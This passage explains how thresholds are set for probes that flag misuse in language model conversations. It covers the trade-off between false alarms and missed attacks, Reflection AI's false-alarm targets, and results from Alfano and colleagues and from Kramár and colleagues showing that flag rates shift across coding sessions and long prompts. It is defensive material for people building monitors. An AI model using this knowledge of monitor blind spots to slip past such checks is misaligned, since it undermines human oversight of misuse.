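One extra percentage point of false alarms is therefore worth accepting only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. This trade-off stays fixed, while the error rates can change. Suppose a threshold with a 0.2% false-alarm rate misses 20% of attacks, and a lower one with a 0.5% rate misses 16%. Their weighted errors are 110 and 105, so the procedure selects the lower threshold. If an update reduced the misses at the higher threshold to 17%, its weighted error would fall to 95 and the procedure would select it instead, even if nothing else had changed.

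The method suits a developer who can say how bad each error is, but it needs labelled attacks as well as benign prompts. Repeating it after an update will probably also change the number of false alarms, possibly by a lot, which would be a problem for customers who have planned their work around a certain number.

Reflection AI, whose probe Alfano and colleagues describe, sets thresholds to meet a target false-alarm rate. It uses separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance because benign examples of the two score differently. It then moves both thresholds together until the probe flags at most 5% of benign validation conversations, or 1% for a stricter setting. The company counts whole conversations because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless session.

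Alfano and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to other data. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign test conversations and 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity questions, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A company that served only programmers could lower the thresholds considerably and catch more misuse without flagging more than 5% of harmless sessions.

The Gemini results contain a more serious mismatch, because the prompts used to choose the threshold were all short. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.2% of very long ones, but another probe design flagged 1.1% of the short prompts and 82% of the long ones. A developer who tested the second probe only on short prompts would not notice the problem, and resetting its threshold on more short prompts would not fix it.
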